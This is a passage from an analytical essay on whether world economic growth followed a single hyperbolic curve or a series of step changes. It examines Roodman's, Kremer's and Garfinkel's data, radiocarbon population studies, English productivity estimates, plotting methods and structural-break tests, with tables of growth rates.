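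Roodman used these ranges to give less weight to doubtful figures. An observation from 10,000 BCE counts a third as much as a modern one, and one from AD 1 about half as much. He also used the ranges to set the margins for his check on the ancient figures, which barely changed B or the date of the explosion. That check is the best evidence that bad data do not matter much.

But the check moved all the figures in the same direction, and an error at a single date can change estimated growth much more. The table compares the two effects. It uses Roodman's margins of error, which multiply or divide output by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in AD 1 and 1.4 in 1500, and combines Maddison's incomes with Kremer's populations from AD 1 onwards.

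| Change to the data | Output growth, 10,000 BCE–AD 1 | Output growth, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039% a year | 0.074% a year |
| All figures lowered | 0.042% a year | 0.103% a year |
| All figures raised | 0.037% a year | 0.045% a year |
| Only AD 1 lowered | 0.032% a year | 0.124% a year |
| Only AD 1 raised | 0.047% a year | 0.024% a year |

Growth speeds up after AD 1 in both versions of Roodman's check. But if only the AD 1 figure is wrong, growth after that date could have been four times as fast as before, or half as fast. Both possibilities are within the published margin of error.

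Most such errors would probably change Roodman's estimate of B very little, because it depends mainly on the enormous difference between ancient and modern growth. But a stable B does not favour the single curve over a few steps, since a history with one sudden jump also gives a B above zero. The two readings differ in the path between the ancient and modern rates, which the check barely tests.

It also leaves out errors that a margin around each figure would not capture. The compilers may have chosen figures to fit a curve, which would make the errors at different dates related. The rule linking income to population may be wrong between benchmark dates, as it seems to be after the Black Death. The series may also miss booms and collapses, and shifting all of it up or down would not restore them.

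Population data are poor for recent centuries too. Garfinkel points out that world figures for 1500 to 1800 still rest on guesses for most regions, and that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%. Even so, HYDE's margin is three times as wide in AD 1 as in 1700. Errors of this kind are far too small to explain the rise in growth from less than 0.1% a year before 1500 to well over 1% after 1820. It is much harder to tell whether growth was already rising before 1500, and that takes evidence from outside the atlas, such as radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites.

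## Was growth already speeding up before 1700?

If a single curve describes world output, growth must have sped up throughout the farming era, because the economy kept getting larger. Output rose roughly 250-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, which, with B at 0.55, should have made growth about twenty times faster. Under the step-change reading, the growth rate could instead have been constant, as in Hanson's farming mode, or irregular. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to the curve is a series of irregular surges and collapses, with growth staying below some rough limit on how fast a farming economy could grow.

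The curve predicts a smaller acceleration for the better-documented part of the era. Output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, which should have multiplied the growth rate by only 2.4, a change that a few plagues could hide.

Flat wages before 1700 are no evidence against the hyperbolic curve, because the disagreement is about total output, not output per person. Under the Malthusian condition, total output could accelerate for thousands of years without raising wages. For most of the farming era, population is the only available proxy for output.

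### Garfinkel's regressions

For *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel took world population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE and fitted the equation

growth rate of population = a·P^b

where b does the same job as B. He then added later data points one at a time to see how the estimate changed. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The estimate does not become clearly larger than zero until about 1750.

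That interval rules out a b of 1, the strict version of hyperbolic growth that von Foerster and Kremer found, but not 0.4, which would still be hyperbolic and lead to a singularity. Roodman made this objection in the discussion under the post, and Garfinkel accepted it. Garfinkel also found that an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbolic one from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, but that hyperbola also had a b of 1. The population estimates for the years before 1700 are compatible with either steady growth or a moderate acceleration.

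Weighting each growth rate by the length of its interval changes the result, putting b clearly above zero for most end dates, though still below 1. The weighting is reasonable because a single plague affects an average over 5,000 years much less than an average over one century. But the change depends mostly on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When Garfinkel removed it, b was again not clearly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

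In Kremer's data, population rose from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, or 0.0045% a year. If the population in 10,000 BCE was really 1 million, which nobody can rule out, growth was seven times as fast. The interval also covers the beginnings of farming, when growth rises in Hanson's step-change model too. Both the hyperbolic and step-change readings predict slow growth then and faster growth later, so even a reliable figure would not help much to choose between them.

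Garfinkel gives his own regressions little weight. He assumed independent errors instead of using Roodman's method, and he thinks the data are so poor that only a very clear result would mean much.

### Carrying later growth backwards

Christiano thinks a regression on growth rates is the wrong tool because it is so sensitive to noise, and prefers to compare growth over the longest possible spans. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, in the 10,000 years before AD 1. In Roodman's series it grew only about 50-fold. For an error in the starting figure alone to explain the difference, the whole world would have to have had only about 15,000 people in 10,000 BCE. So growth must have sped up at some point.

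The weak point is again the figure for AD 1. A higher figure would imply slower growth after that date and faster growth before it. Christiano gives the example of an economy that only doubled between AD 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 100-fold over the earlier period, which is much easier to believe. The table shows the test applied to output and population, using Roodman's and Kremer's figures for the earlier period.

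| Series | Growth after AD 1 | Same rate carried back 10,000 years | Growth in the data, 10,000 BCE–AD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output to 1700 | 5-fold | 13,000-fold | 50-fold |
| Output to 1700, if AD 1 was 50% higher | 3.3-fold | 1,200-fold | 74-fold |
| Population to 1500 | 2.5-fold | 450-fold | 43-fold |
| Population to 1500, if AD 1 was 50% higher | 1.7-fold | 30-fold | 64-fold |

The end date matters a lot. For population up to 1500, the acceleration disappears if the true AD 1 figure was 36% higher than the one in Kremer's data. An error that large is quite possible, given the spread of Roman estimates that Book and Sword reports. For output up to 1700, the true AD 1 figure would have to be about 2.2 times the one in Roodman's series, slightly outside the margin of 2.1 that Roodman allowed for that date.

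Most of the robust acceleration comes from the two centuries after 1500, when output grew by over 0.2% a year, about three times the average for the previous fifteen centuries. Christiano argues that anyone who believes in separate revolutions therefore has to start the industrial one by 1500. Garfinkel agrees that growth was far greater between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but says a transition lasting a few hundred years would produce the same pattern. That is a fair reply, though it makes the change much less sudden than the word "step" suggests.

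They also disagree about how much weight to give the long early period. Christiano expects growth to speed up about once every few doublings of output, however many years those take. World output doubled only about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, so Christiano treats those 11,500 years as roughly equal in importance to the five centuries after them. Several thousand years without acceleration would then be weak evidence against the curve, because they contain so few doublings. Someone who expects accelerations to occur at random, at a fixed average rate per thousand years, would treat the same period as much stronger evidence.

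### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population changes without relying on the atlas. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so archaeologists can date charcoal, seeds and bones. More people leave more of these remains, so with thousands of dates from one region, the number from each century should roughly follow the region's population at the time.

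In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), Zahid, Robinson and Kelly applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Each date is a range of possible years, so they added up the probabilities for each year across all the dates. They also corrected for older remains being more likely to have been lost. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier studies had found similar rates in Australia, in North America as a whole, and in Europe, where people were taking up farming. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not speed up long-run growth, and that the global climate or human biology probably determined the growth rate.

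This result fits neither reading well. The population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 18-fold over those 7,000 years, so on the hyperbolic reading, with B at 0.55, growth should have been nearly five times faster by the end. Kremer's theory also implies that Australia, small and isolated, should have grown more slowly than Europe. The step-change reading has a problem too, because foragers growing at 0.041% a year grew more than a hundred times as fast as Hanson's foraging mode, which removes the jump at the start of farming. Taken at face value, the result best fits a history in which the only jump was the industrial one.

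There are reasons for some caution about this result. Zahid and colleagues chose the years from 13,000 to 6,000 ago because growth in that period looked exponential. Over the next 3,000 years, the number of radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado levels off and then declines. Zahid and colleagues did not fit an accelerating curve for comparison. They also checked their rate against world population estimates that they call completely independent. Those estimates don't depend on radiocarbon dates, but they come from HYDE, and therefore largely from McEvedy and Jones, so they are not necessarily reliable.

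The correction for lost remains matters too. The formula used gives a date from 13,000 years ago 2.4 times as much weight as one from 6,000 years ago. Without it, growth would have been about 0.053% a year instead of 0.041%. That changes the average only slightly, but a slightly different correction could make a steady growth rate appear to change over time, or a changing one appear steady.

Such steady growth is also strange. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with death rates like those of modern foragers, women would need 4.11 children each for a population to grow by 0.04% a year. With 4.15 children, growth would double. Something must therefore have kept births and deaths almost exactly in balance for thousands of years. The Malthusian condition would do that, but then the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the land's capacity to feed people was rising, and the two readings disagree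 about that.

Downey, Bocaege and colleagues concluded instead that Europe's population grew faster after farming arrived. The share of cemetery skeletons from children and adolescents rose, a sign of higher birth rates. Radiocarbon dates also show faster growth, and the two kinds of evidence are correlated. Zahid and colleagues reply that cemeteries don't measure death rates. Both studies could be right if deaths rose to match births within a few centuries, since farming would then have caused a temporary rise in growth without changing the long-run rate.

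### Surges and plateaus

Such spurts are common in the regional studies. According to *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis*, northwest Europe's population grew rapidly between about 4000 and 3600 BCE, then declined until about 3000 BCE. Garfinkel describes a similar pattern in most of the radiocarbon graphs he looked at, with a large, short surge after which population in many regions stays flat or falls. Archaeologists often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. Average growth over the few thousand years around a surge was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500.

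Garfinkel worked from published graphs and left the statistics to Alex Lintz, whose master's thesis tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data. Lintz found a few jumps, a lot of stagnation and no clear long-term pattern until the last few hundred years. China's population, for example, seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. Larger populations did not reliably grow faster. Lintz describes the thesis as rushed and full of caveats, so it adds only a little to Garfinkel's impression.

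Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, use a worldwide database to ask how often population fell after farming arrived. They note that researchers don't yet know whether such declines are a normal result of early farming or depend on other conditions.

Christiano is not convinced that any of this counts against the hyperbolic curve. Growth that accelerates on average but with large random shocks also produces surges and plateaus, and two exponentials joined together will fit such a history well even if the underlying process never changed. The explanations for the surges also look suspicious, because the surges do not follow any one invention or change in climate. Most of these regions already had some farming, and Garfinkel concedes that archaeologists may partly be defining "intensive" farming by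 the surge that followed it.

The curve also describes only the world total. If Europe surged in one millennium and China in another, the total could rise quite smoothly even though every region grew in jumps. Regional surges are therefore good evidence against a version of Kremer's theory in which each isolated population follows its own smooth curve, but much weaker evidence against a smooth curve for the world.

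The method may also fail for the periods that matter most. Christiano does not trust it when people are changing how they live and what they make, because a village of farmers may leave more charcoal per person than a band of hunters. The atmosphere's radiocarbon content has also varied, so archaeologists need a calibration curve to turn measurements into calendar years, and bends in that curve can create false peaks. Zahid and colleagues think this caused several of the spikes in their own data. When the Santa Fe Institute announced a new statistical method by Michael Price and colleagues, it said that calibration and measurement error easily skew the usual one. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two readings.

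### England since the Domesday Book

England has far better records. Historians have reconstructed its output for every year from 1270, using manorial accounts, farmers' probate inventories, customs records and other sources. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, summarises this work and adds an estimate for 1086 from the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of English land. The first row of the table is calculated from those estimates, and the others are Broadberry's own growth rates. They cover England up to 1700 and Great Britain after that.

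| Period | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) | Total output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1086–1270 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 1270s–1300s | 0.27 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| 1300s–1350s | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.64 |
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06 | 0.76 | −0.30 |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.21 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
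| 1600s–1650s | 0.51 | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| 1650s–1700 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34 | 0.74 | 2.08 |

Output per person grew slightly faster in the half-century after the Black Death than in the first half of the nineteenth century. But total output shrank in the decades after the plague, and the survivors were better off mainly because each had more land. Someone who looked only at living standards would mistake this contraction for an early burst of growth.

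Total output grew in two long expansions before 1700, by 0.56% a year from 1086 to 1270 and by about 0.58% a year from the 1450s to 1700. Between them it fell, and it did not regain its 1270s level until around 1560. The second expansion was hardly faster than the first, although the economy was on average larger. Growth did not clearly accelerate until after 1750. The figure for 1086 is rough and depends on assuming that prices did not rise before 1166, but population alone grew by 0.51% a year.

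Broadberry points instead to economic contractions becoming rarer and milder. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions tended to get smaller after about 1670, as the economy grew and diversified. On this account, the Industrial Revolution had less to do with faster growth in good years than with fewer bad years. That change could happen gradually or suddenly, but it helps explain why Britain's boom lasted when earlier booms had not.

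### When English productivity began to rise

Output can grow just because a population is recovering from a plague, so a better test of the ideas feedback loop is productivity, meaning how much people produce with given amounts of labour, land and capital. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, working paper 2021, final version 2025) estimates productivity in England from 1250 to 1870.

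Their method starts from the fact that workers on crowded land earn less. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population both tended to rise. In its simplest form, the relationship is

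log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death, which cut the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they get 0.70, meaning that a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. They then attribute any change in wages that population does not explain to productivity.

They also built fuller versions of the model. The table shows productivity growth per decade in each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

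| What the model includes | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 9) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| Also capital and birth and death rates | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| Also the falling importance of land (preferred) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

All three versions show no growth for three and a half centuries, and the most likely date for the first change is 1600. That is well before steam power and before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with securing property rights. But the date is uncertain. In the simplest version, there is a 60% chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680.

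The size of the later jump in productivity growth depends heavily on how the model treats land. With coal, energy no longer had to be grown on land, and once Bouscasse and colleagues allow for this, their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 falls from 16% a decade to 5%. This changes how much of the Industrial Revolution seems to come from a sudden improvement in productivity and how much from escaping a shortage of land, but not how fast output grew. The land explanation is close to Garfinkel's argument about fossil fuels.

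Three and a half centuries of zero growth do little to favor the step-change reading over Kremer's theory, which also predicts very little growth for that period. World population grew by about 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500 in Kremer's data, which with an α of 0.70 implies productivity growth of 0.4% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that this rate lies well inside their interval. It would have raised productivity by only about 15% in 350 years, too little to distinguish from zero even with England's records.

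The model also cannot show whether growth rose smoothly after 1600. It allows average growth to change at only two dates, one of them fixed at 1810, so its results will show steps either way. Within the middle period, the simplest version gives growth of 3.2% a decade for 1600–1640, 4.2% for 1640–1680 and 4.5% for 1680–1810, which looks more like a gradual rise. Formal tests for breaks in British output address this question more directly.

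Other productivity series disagree about when growth began. Gregory Clark's series, the most comprehensive until Bouscasse and colleagues published theirs, shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while theirs shows it 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Hansen and colleagues, like Clark, found no sign of early growth, with farm productivity stagnating for 300 years after the fifteenth century. But Clark thought only measurement error could explain the swings in his series, which is a reason to prefer the newer estimates from Bouscasse and colleagues.

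In Broadberry's table, output growth rises in every period from the early 1300s to 1600, from −0.64% to 0.81% a year, because the plagues ended and the population slowly recovered. Productivity was flat throughout, though the output figures alone look like part of a hyperbolic curve. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that making up just half of a plague's losses took more than a century. Recovery probably also explains some of the speed-up in world growth after 1400.

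### China and the American crops

The history of China, the largest economy with long records, is hard to read as a steady acceleration. Garfinkel notes that by one set of estimates, English income per person in 1700 was about the same as China's in 1000. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil considers early Han China, from roughly 200 BCE to 1 CE, the most inventive society before nineteenth-century Britain. If his ranking is even roughly right, invention did not simply increase with population.

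Total output and income per person also followed different paths in China. The population appears to have doubled in the eighteenth century, so even if income per person fell by the full quarter estimated for 1600 to 1840, total output would have risen by half. Growth in China's total output had therefore sped up before the country had any industrial revolution.

Garfinkel thinks the arrival of maize and potatoes hides how fast Europe and China would otherwise have been growing. New crops raise the number of people the land can feed, but only once, so population grows quickly until it reaches the new limit and then slows. This could still fit the single curve, since ships capable of crossing the Atlantic were a product of accumulated ideas, as Garfinkel acknowledges. But a few such one-time gains at irregular dates would also fit a history of surges and plateaus.

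It is unclear how much American crops mattered before 1700. Nunn and Qian looked for the potato's effect on population after 1750, and Guinnane showed how much their result depends on guesswork. World population was already growing by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, four times its average rate since AD 1. If the underlying growth rate stayed at that earlier average between 1500 and 1800, temporary causes must account for about 390 million of the 475 million people added. American crops alone are unlikely to account for that many. Together with recovery from the Black Death, they could explain a good part of the growth, but the population figures are too rough to show how much remains unexplained.

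## What a plot of growth rate against output can and cannot show

With so little certain about growth before 1700, people often judge the two readings by looking at the whole record at once, in a plot of the growth rate against output. Taking logarithms of g = s·y^B gives

log g = log s + B·log y

On logarithmic axes, hyperbolic growth is a straight line of slope B and exponential growth is a flat line. A history of step changes is a staircase, flat within each era with a jump between eras.

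AI Impacts drew a version of this plot from DeLong's output series, using doubling times instead of growth rates. Each time the world economy doubled in size, its annual increase in output grew by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75. Under exponential growth, that factor would have been 2. The growth rate therefore rose by a factor of 2^0.5 to 2^0.75 with each doubling, so B is between 0.5 and 0.75.

Growth rates in the plot range over five orders of magnitude, so the economy can't have grown at one constant rate throughout. It could still have moved through several constant rates, each higher than the last, because a line fitted to those would also slope upwards.

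The line also gives unreliable dates for when output would become infinite. AI Impacts extrapolated from growth between about AD 1 and 500 and got a date between 1700 and 2000. Growth from 500 to 1000 gave a date around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gave one in the late twentieth century.

### A line through a single jump

If an economy grew by 0.1% a year from the year 0 to 1700 and by 2% a year from then until 2000, its growth rate would never depend on its size. But if each century's growth rate were plotted against output at the start of that century, on logarithmic axes, the best straight line would have a slope of about 0.67, with a standard error of 0.12. That is within AI Impacts' range, and a standard test would firmly reject a slope of zero, even though the slope is exactly zero within each of the two periods.

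If the same economy starts in 10,000 BCE, the plot gains a hundred centuries of 0.1% growth, and the slope drops to 0.05. A true hyperbola would have the same slope whatever the start date.

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel's similar example ignores the errors around the line. A wrong model usually leaves a pattern in the errors, and Kremer had checked for one. The line's errors on the invented series do follow a pattern. It overstates growth in the seventeenth century (0.2%, twice the true rate), understates it in the eighteenth (0.2%, a tenth of the true rate), and overstates it again in the twentieth (3%). In real data, plagues and bad estimates could easily hide this pattern.

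Measuring the slope within each era is a better test. The table lists the plotted values, calculated from Roodman's output series. Typical output is the geometric mean of output at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Typical output (billion 1990 dollars) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4000–1000 BCE | 8 | 0.07% |
| 1000 BCE–AD 1 | 42 | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 97 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 181 | 0.17% |
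| 1500–1700 | 330 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 542 | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 914 | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,770 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 3,840 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 9,230 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 34,300 | 3.4% |

A line through all eleven points has a slope of about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1. The slope is about 0.2 for the five periods before 1700 and about 0.4 for the five since 1820, each with a standard error of about 0.2. Both are lower than the overall slope, as expected if part of the rise in growth came in a jump. But each estimate uses only five points, and neither can rule out a slope of zero or 0.55.

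Splitting the record where growth rose fastest also biases the test against a hyperbola. It removes that rise from both halves, so even a noisy hyperbolic history would lose some of its slope. A fair comparison has to estimate the break from the data and penalize the model for that extra flexibility, which requires formal model comparison.

### Errors, averages and missing centuries

Growth rates are calculated from the same uncertain output figures they are plotted against, so an error in one figure can move a point on both axes. If an economy grows by 0.1% a year and someone overestimates its output in 1500 by 5%, growth appears to be 0.15% in the fifteenth century and 0.05% in the sixteenth. Plotting each rate against output at the start of the century tilts the line down, because the sixteenth century's low rate is paired with the inflated figure for 1500. Plotting against output at the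 end tilts the line up, because the fifteenth century's high rate is paired with that figure. Using output in the middle of the period, as in the table, roughly balances the two effects.

The same 5% error spread over a thousand years would change the growth rate by only 0.005 percentage points. Growth rates over long periods are therefore less sensitive to bad estimates, but they also hide changes within the period. An economy that grew by 2% a year for fifty years and then did not grow for 950 would appear as a single point at 0.1%. In Roodman's series since 10,000 BCE, the first growth rate covers 5,000 years and the last covers one year, or nine in the version with one figure per decade. The ancient points look steady partly because each one averages dozens of generations.

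Logarithmic axes also cannot show zero or negative growth. AI Impacts' graphs leave out brief periods of decline. In Roodman's series, output did not grow from 200 to 500 or in the thirteenth century, and it shrank in the fourteenth. Leaving out those five centuries raises average growth between AD 1 and 1500 from 0.08% a year to 0.13%. Earlier declines are already averaged into longer periods, so leaving out the later ones makes growth seem to speed up more within the farming era than it did.

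Modern points can also dominate the fit. With yearly data after 1950, 69 of Roodman's 97 growth rates come from the last 0.6% of the period, so an ordinary regression that weighted all 97 equally would mostly describe the post-war economy. Using one point per decade reduces the problem, but a few points at the far right of a plot still have a lot of leverage. In the invented economy, three centuries out of twenty produce the whole slope.

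### Counting down to an assumed date

Roodman's best-known charts have output on the vertical axis and the number of years left before 2047 or 2050 on the horizontal one, both on logarithmic scales. A hyperbola is a straight line here too, because

log y = constant − (1/B)·log(years left)

The points lie close to the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to what Roodman calls "gentle ripples".

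Drawing this chart requires first choosing the date at which output becomes infinite. Roodman took 2047 from his fitted model, so the chart illustrates the model's fit but does not test it independently. The chosen date also affects the slope. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that Johansen and Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for world population and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The exponent is 1/B, so B falls from 1.14 to 0.88 as the assumed date moves from 2030 to 2050.

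The horizontal scale also compresses most of history and stretches the recent period of fast growth, which makes that growth look less steep. On a chart that runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and plots the years remaining until 2047 on a log scale, the first 10,000 years take up 29% of the width, and the two centuries since 1820 take up 35%.

A straight line can fit this chart well even when an economy has no feedback. The invented economy had none, and its growth jumped twentyfold in 1700. With one point per century and an end date of 2047, a straight line still accounts for 92% of the variation in the logarithm of its output. The line's slope implies a B of 0.53, almost the same as Roodman's estimate for the real world.

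### Nielsen's reciprocal plots

Another way to straighten a hyperbola is to plot one divided by output against time, which falls in a straight line to zero if B is exactly 1. The method needs no assumed end date, and a change of pace should appear as a bend.

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, applied it to Maddison's output figures and found a straight line from AD 1000 to 1955. He argues that no point on a straight line could mark the boundary between two kinds of growth, and concludes that there was no take-off and that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of world growth.

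One sound part of the argument in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the GDP/cap Data* (Nielsen 2015) is that dividing one hyperbola by another, as in output per person, can produce a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. Nielsen's fitted curves give an income per person of $508 in AD 1, $559 in 1500 and $1,600 in 1950, with no break. A rise in living standards that looks sudden therefore does not prove a change of regime.

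The claim about output is much weaker. Maddison's benchmarks from 1000 to 1820 give only five points. Any two points fix a line, so only three are left to test it, and those are partly guesses. Nielsen acknowledges the large gaps in the data before 1500. He also leaves AD 1, when output was 77% above the line, out of the fit. If the figure for AD 1 is right, output grew only about a fifth as fast over the next thousand years as the line implies.

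A reciprocal plot also makes differences hard to see in the period that matters most. As output rises, its reciprocal approaches zero, so everything after 1820 lies in the bottom sixth of a chart that starts in 1000. In 1913, output in Roodman's series, which also builds on Maddison's figures, was 40% above Nielsen's line, but that gap takes up less than 2% of the chart's height. The difference is clearer in the growth rates.

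| Period | Growth on Nielsen's line | Growth in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.28% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.49% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.80% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 12% | 4.9% |

The line fits the data well from 1700 to 1870. Over the next four decades, as industry spread, world growth was about two-thirds above the line, which looks a good deal like a take-off.

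A straight line also fits the reciprocal of the invented economy's output, accounting for 97% of the variation, and reaches zero around 1913, when nothing special happens to that economy. Nielsen's own lines reach zero in 1972 with one edition of Maddison's data and in 1979 with an earlier one, but output did not become infinite in either year. He explains that growth was "diverted to a slower trajectory" from about 1955 and that its mechanism must have changed. But a change of mechanism is a change of regime, and having accepted one, he can't rule out others on principle.

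Nielsen's regional results make a single world mechanism harder to believe. The line for the former Soviet Union reaches zero in 1897, the one for Eastern Europe in 1915 and the one for Western Europe in 1929. Adding up such curves would make world output infinite in 1897. World output stayed near its line until 1955 only because these regions had left theirs by about 1910 while others grew. In Africa, the reciprocal falls 4.2 times as steeply after 1820 as before. Nielsen attributes this to colonisation and does not call it a take-off, since Africa's economy was already growing. But in the hyperbolic equation, the steeper slope means that an economy of a given size suddenly grew four times as fast, which is a step change in the ordinary sense.

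Yakovenko used the same kind of plot for world population and reached the opposite conclusion about the Industrial Revolution. He finds two curves that meet in 1693, the second with a slope about four times as steep, and attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. The growth rate rises with population on both curves, but it jumps from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year where they meet. This combines the hyperbolic and step-change readings.

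The date of the jump is doubtful. His figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which relies heavily on interpolation. In Roodman's population series, growth was 0.24% a year in the sixteenth century and 0.08% in the seventeenth, so part of the jump around 1700 may be a recovery from slow growth in the seventeenth century.

### The points since 1960

The data for recent decades are good, so the prediction is easy to check. World output grew by an average of 4.7% a year between 1955 and 1965. By 2019 it was 8.76 times its 1960 level, and with B at 0.55 the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 8.76^0.55, or 3.3, to 15% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other years. Actual growth is the average over the ten years around each date, except in the last two rows, which are for single years.

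| Year | Output (1960 = 1) | Growth predicted from 1960 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.6 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| 1980 | 2.4 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 1990 | 3.2 | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 4.4 | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 6.4 | 12.9% | 3.6% |
| 2019 | 8.8 | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| 2026 | about 10.8 | about 17% | 3.1% (forecast) |

The last row assumes that output has grown by 3% a year since 2019 and uses the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast reported by ABC News. The year 2026 is not unusually bad, since the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth at 3.3% in 2024.

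The prediction would still be wrong with a lower B, because any B above zero implies that the growth rate should have risen since 1960, and it fell. The slope between 1960 and 2019 is about −0.2. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), which fits a curve to World Bank growth rates, finds them settling towards a constant 2.5% a year and calls world growth approximately exponential.

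However, how far growth has fallen below the line depends on where the line starts. Growth was exceptionally fast around 1960. A line with a slope of 0.55 gives 7.8% for 2019 if it starts from 1700–1820, which is still far too high, and 3.6% if it starts from 1500–1700, which is not far from the actual 2.9%.

A supporter of the single curve could therefore say that growth surged above the line for a long period in the nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries and has now returned to it. In the step-change reading, the same points show growth rising to a new, roughly flat level. The two readings differ about what comes next. If output grows at 3% a year, it will reach twice its 2019 level in about 2042, when growth on the line from 1500–1700 would be 5.3%.

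## Testing one curve against several regimes

A hyperbola and a series of step changes both start low and end high, so either can fit the record of world output fairly closely. To choose between them, we need to know how far the data can deviate from each, which requires an error process: a description of how large random shocks are and how long their effects last. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that without one, even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline would fit, because its supporters could call every miss an error.

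The error process also determines how much each observation counts. If a plague leaves output below a curve for three centuries, a method with independent errors counts each century's shortfall as separate evidence against the curve. Roodman's model carries shocks forward, so the three shortfalls count as one piece of evidence.

A fair test must also penalize flexibility, since a model with more adjustable parameters will fit better even if those parameters mean nothing. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule, raises a model's score for making the data more probable and lowers it for each parameter, by about four points with 54 observations. Statisticians usually treat a lead of ten points as very strong evidence. Christiano similarly argued that someone who thinks one curve and three exponentials equally likely must spread the belief in three exponentials over many more combinations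 of parameter values, so each combination starts out less likely.

Finally, a model should forecast data it was not fitted to. This is the hardest check to pass by chance, although the people choosing the models already know how history turned out.

### Structural-break tests

A structural-break test checks whether a model's parameters changed at some date. If we know the date in advance, we fit the model once to the whole series and once to each side of the date, and see whether the separate fits reduce the errors by more than chance would explain. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 this way, and the result depended on whether the data ended in 1960 or continued past it.

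If we don't know the date of a break, we repeat the comparison for every possible date and keep the largest result. The largest of many chance results is bigger than a typical one, so the 5% threshold for a change in one coefficient has to rise from 3.8 to about 8.7. Someone who picks a date from a graph and then applies the lower threshold will find too many breaks.

The search also has to skip dates near either end, commonly the first and last 15% of observations, because too few would remain on one side. The version of Roodman's series with one figure per decade after 1950 has 35 growth rates, so the search would skip the first five, which run from 10,000 to 1000 BCE. It therefore could not find Hanson's farming transition, in 4856 BCE, however sharp it was.

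Even in the middle of the series, such tests have little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real change. Roodman's series has twelve growth rates for the centuries from 500 to 1700. They average 0.13% a year and typically differ from that average by 0.13 percentage points. With B at 0.55, the curve implies that growth was about 0.05 points faster in the last six centuries than in the first six, but the standard error of that difference is 0.07. If the curve were right, a test at the 5% level would detect the rise about one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, we would need sixteen times as many centuries. The actual rise was 0.04 points, which is close to the curve's prediction but well within what chance would produce if growth had been constant.

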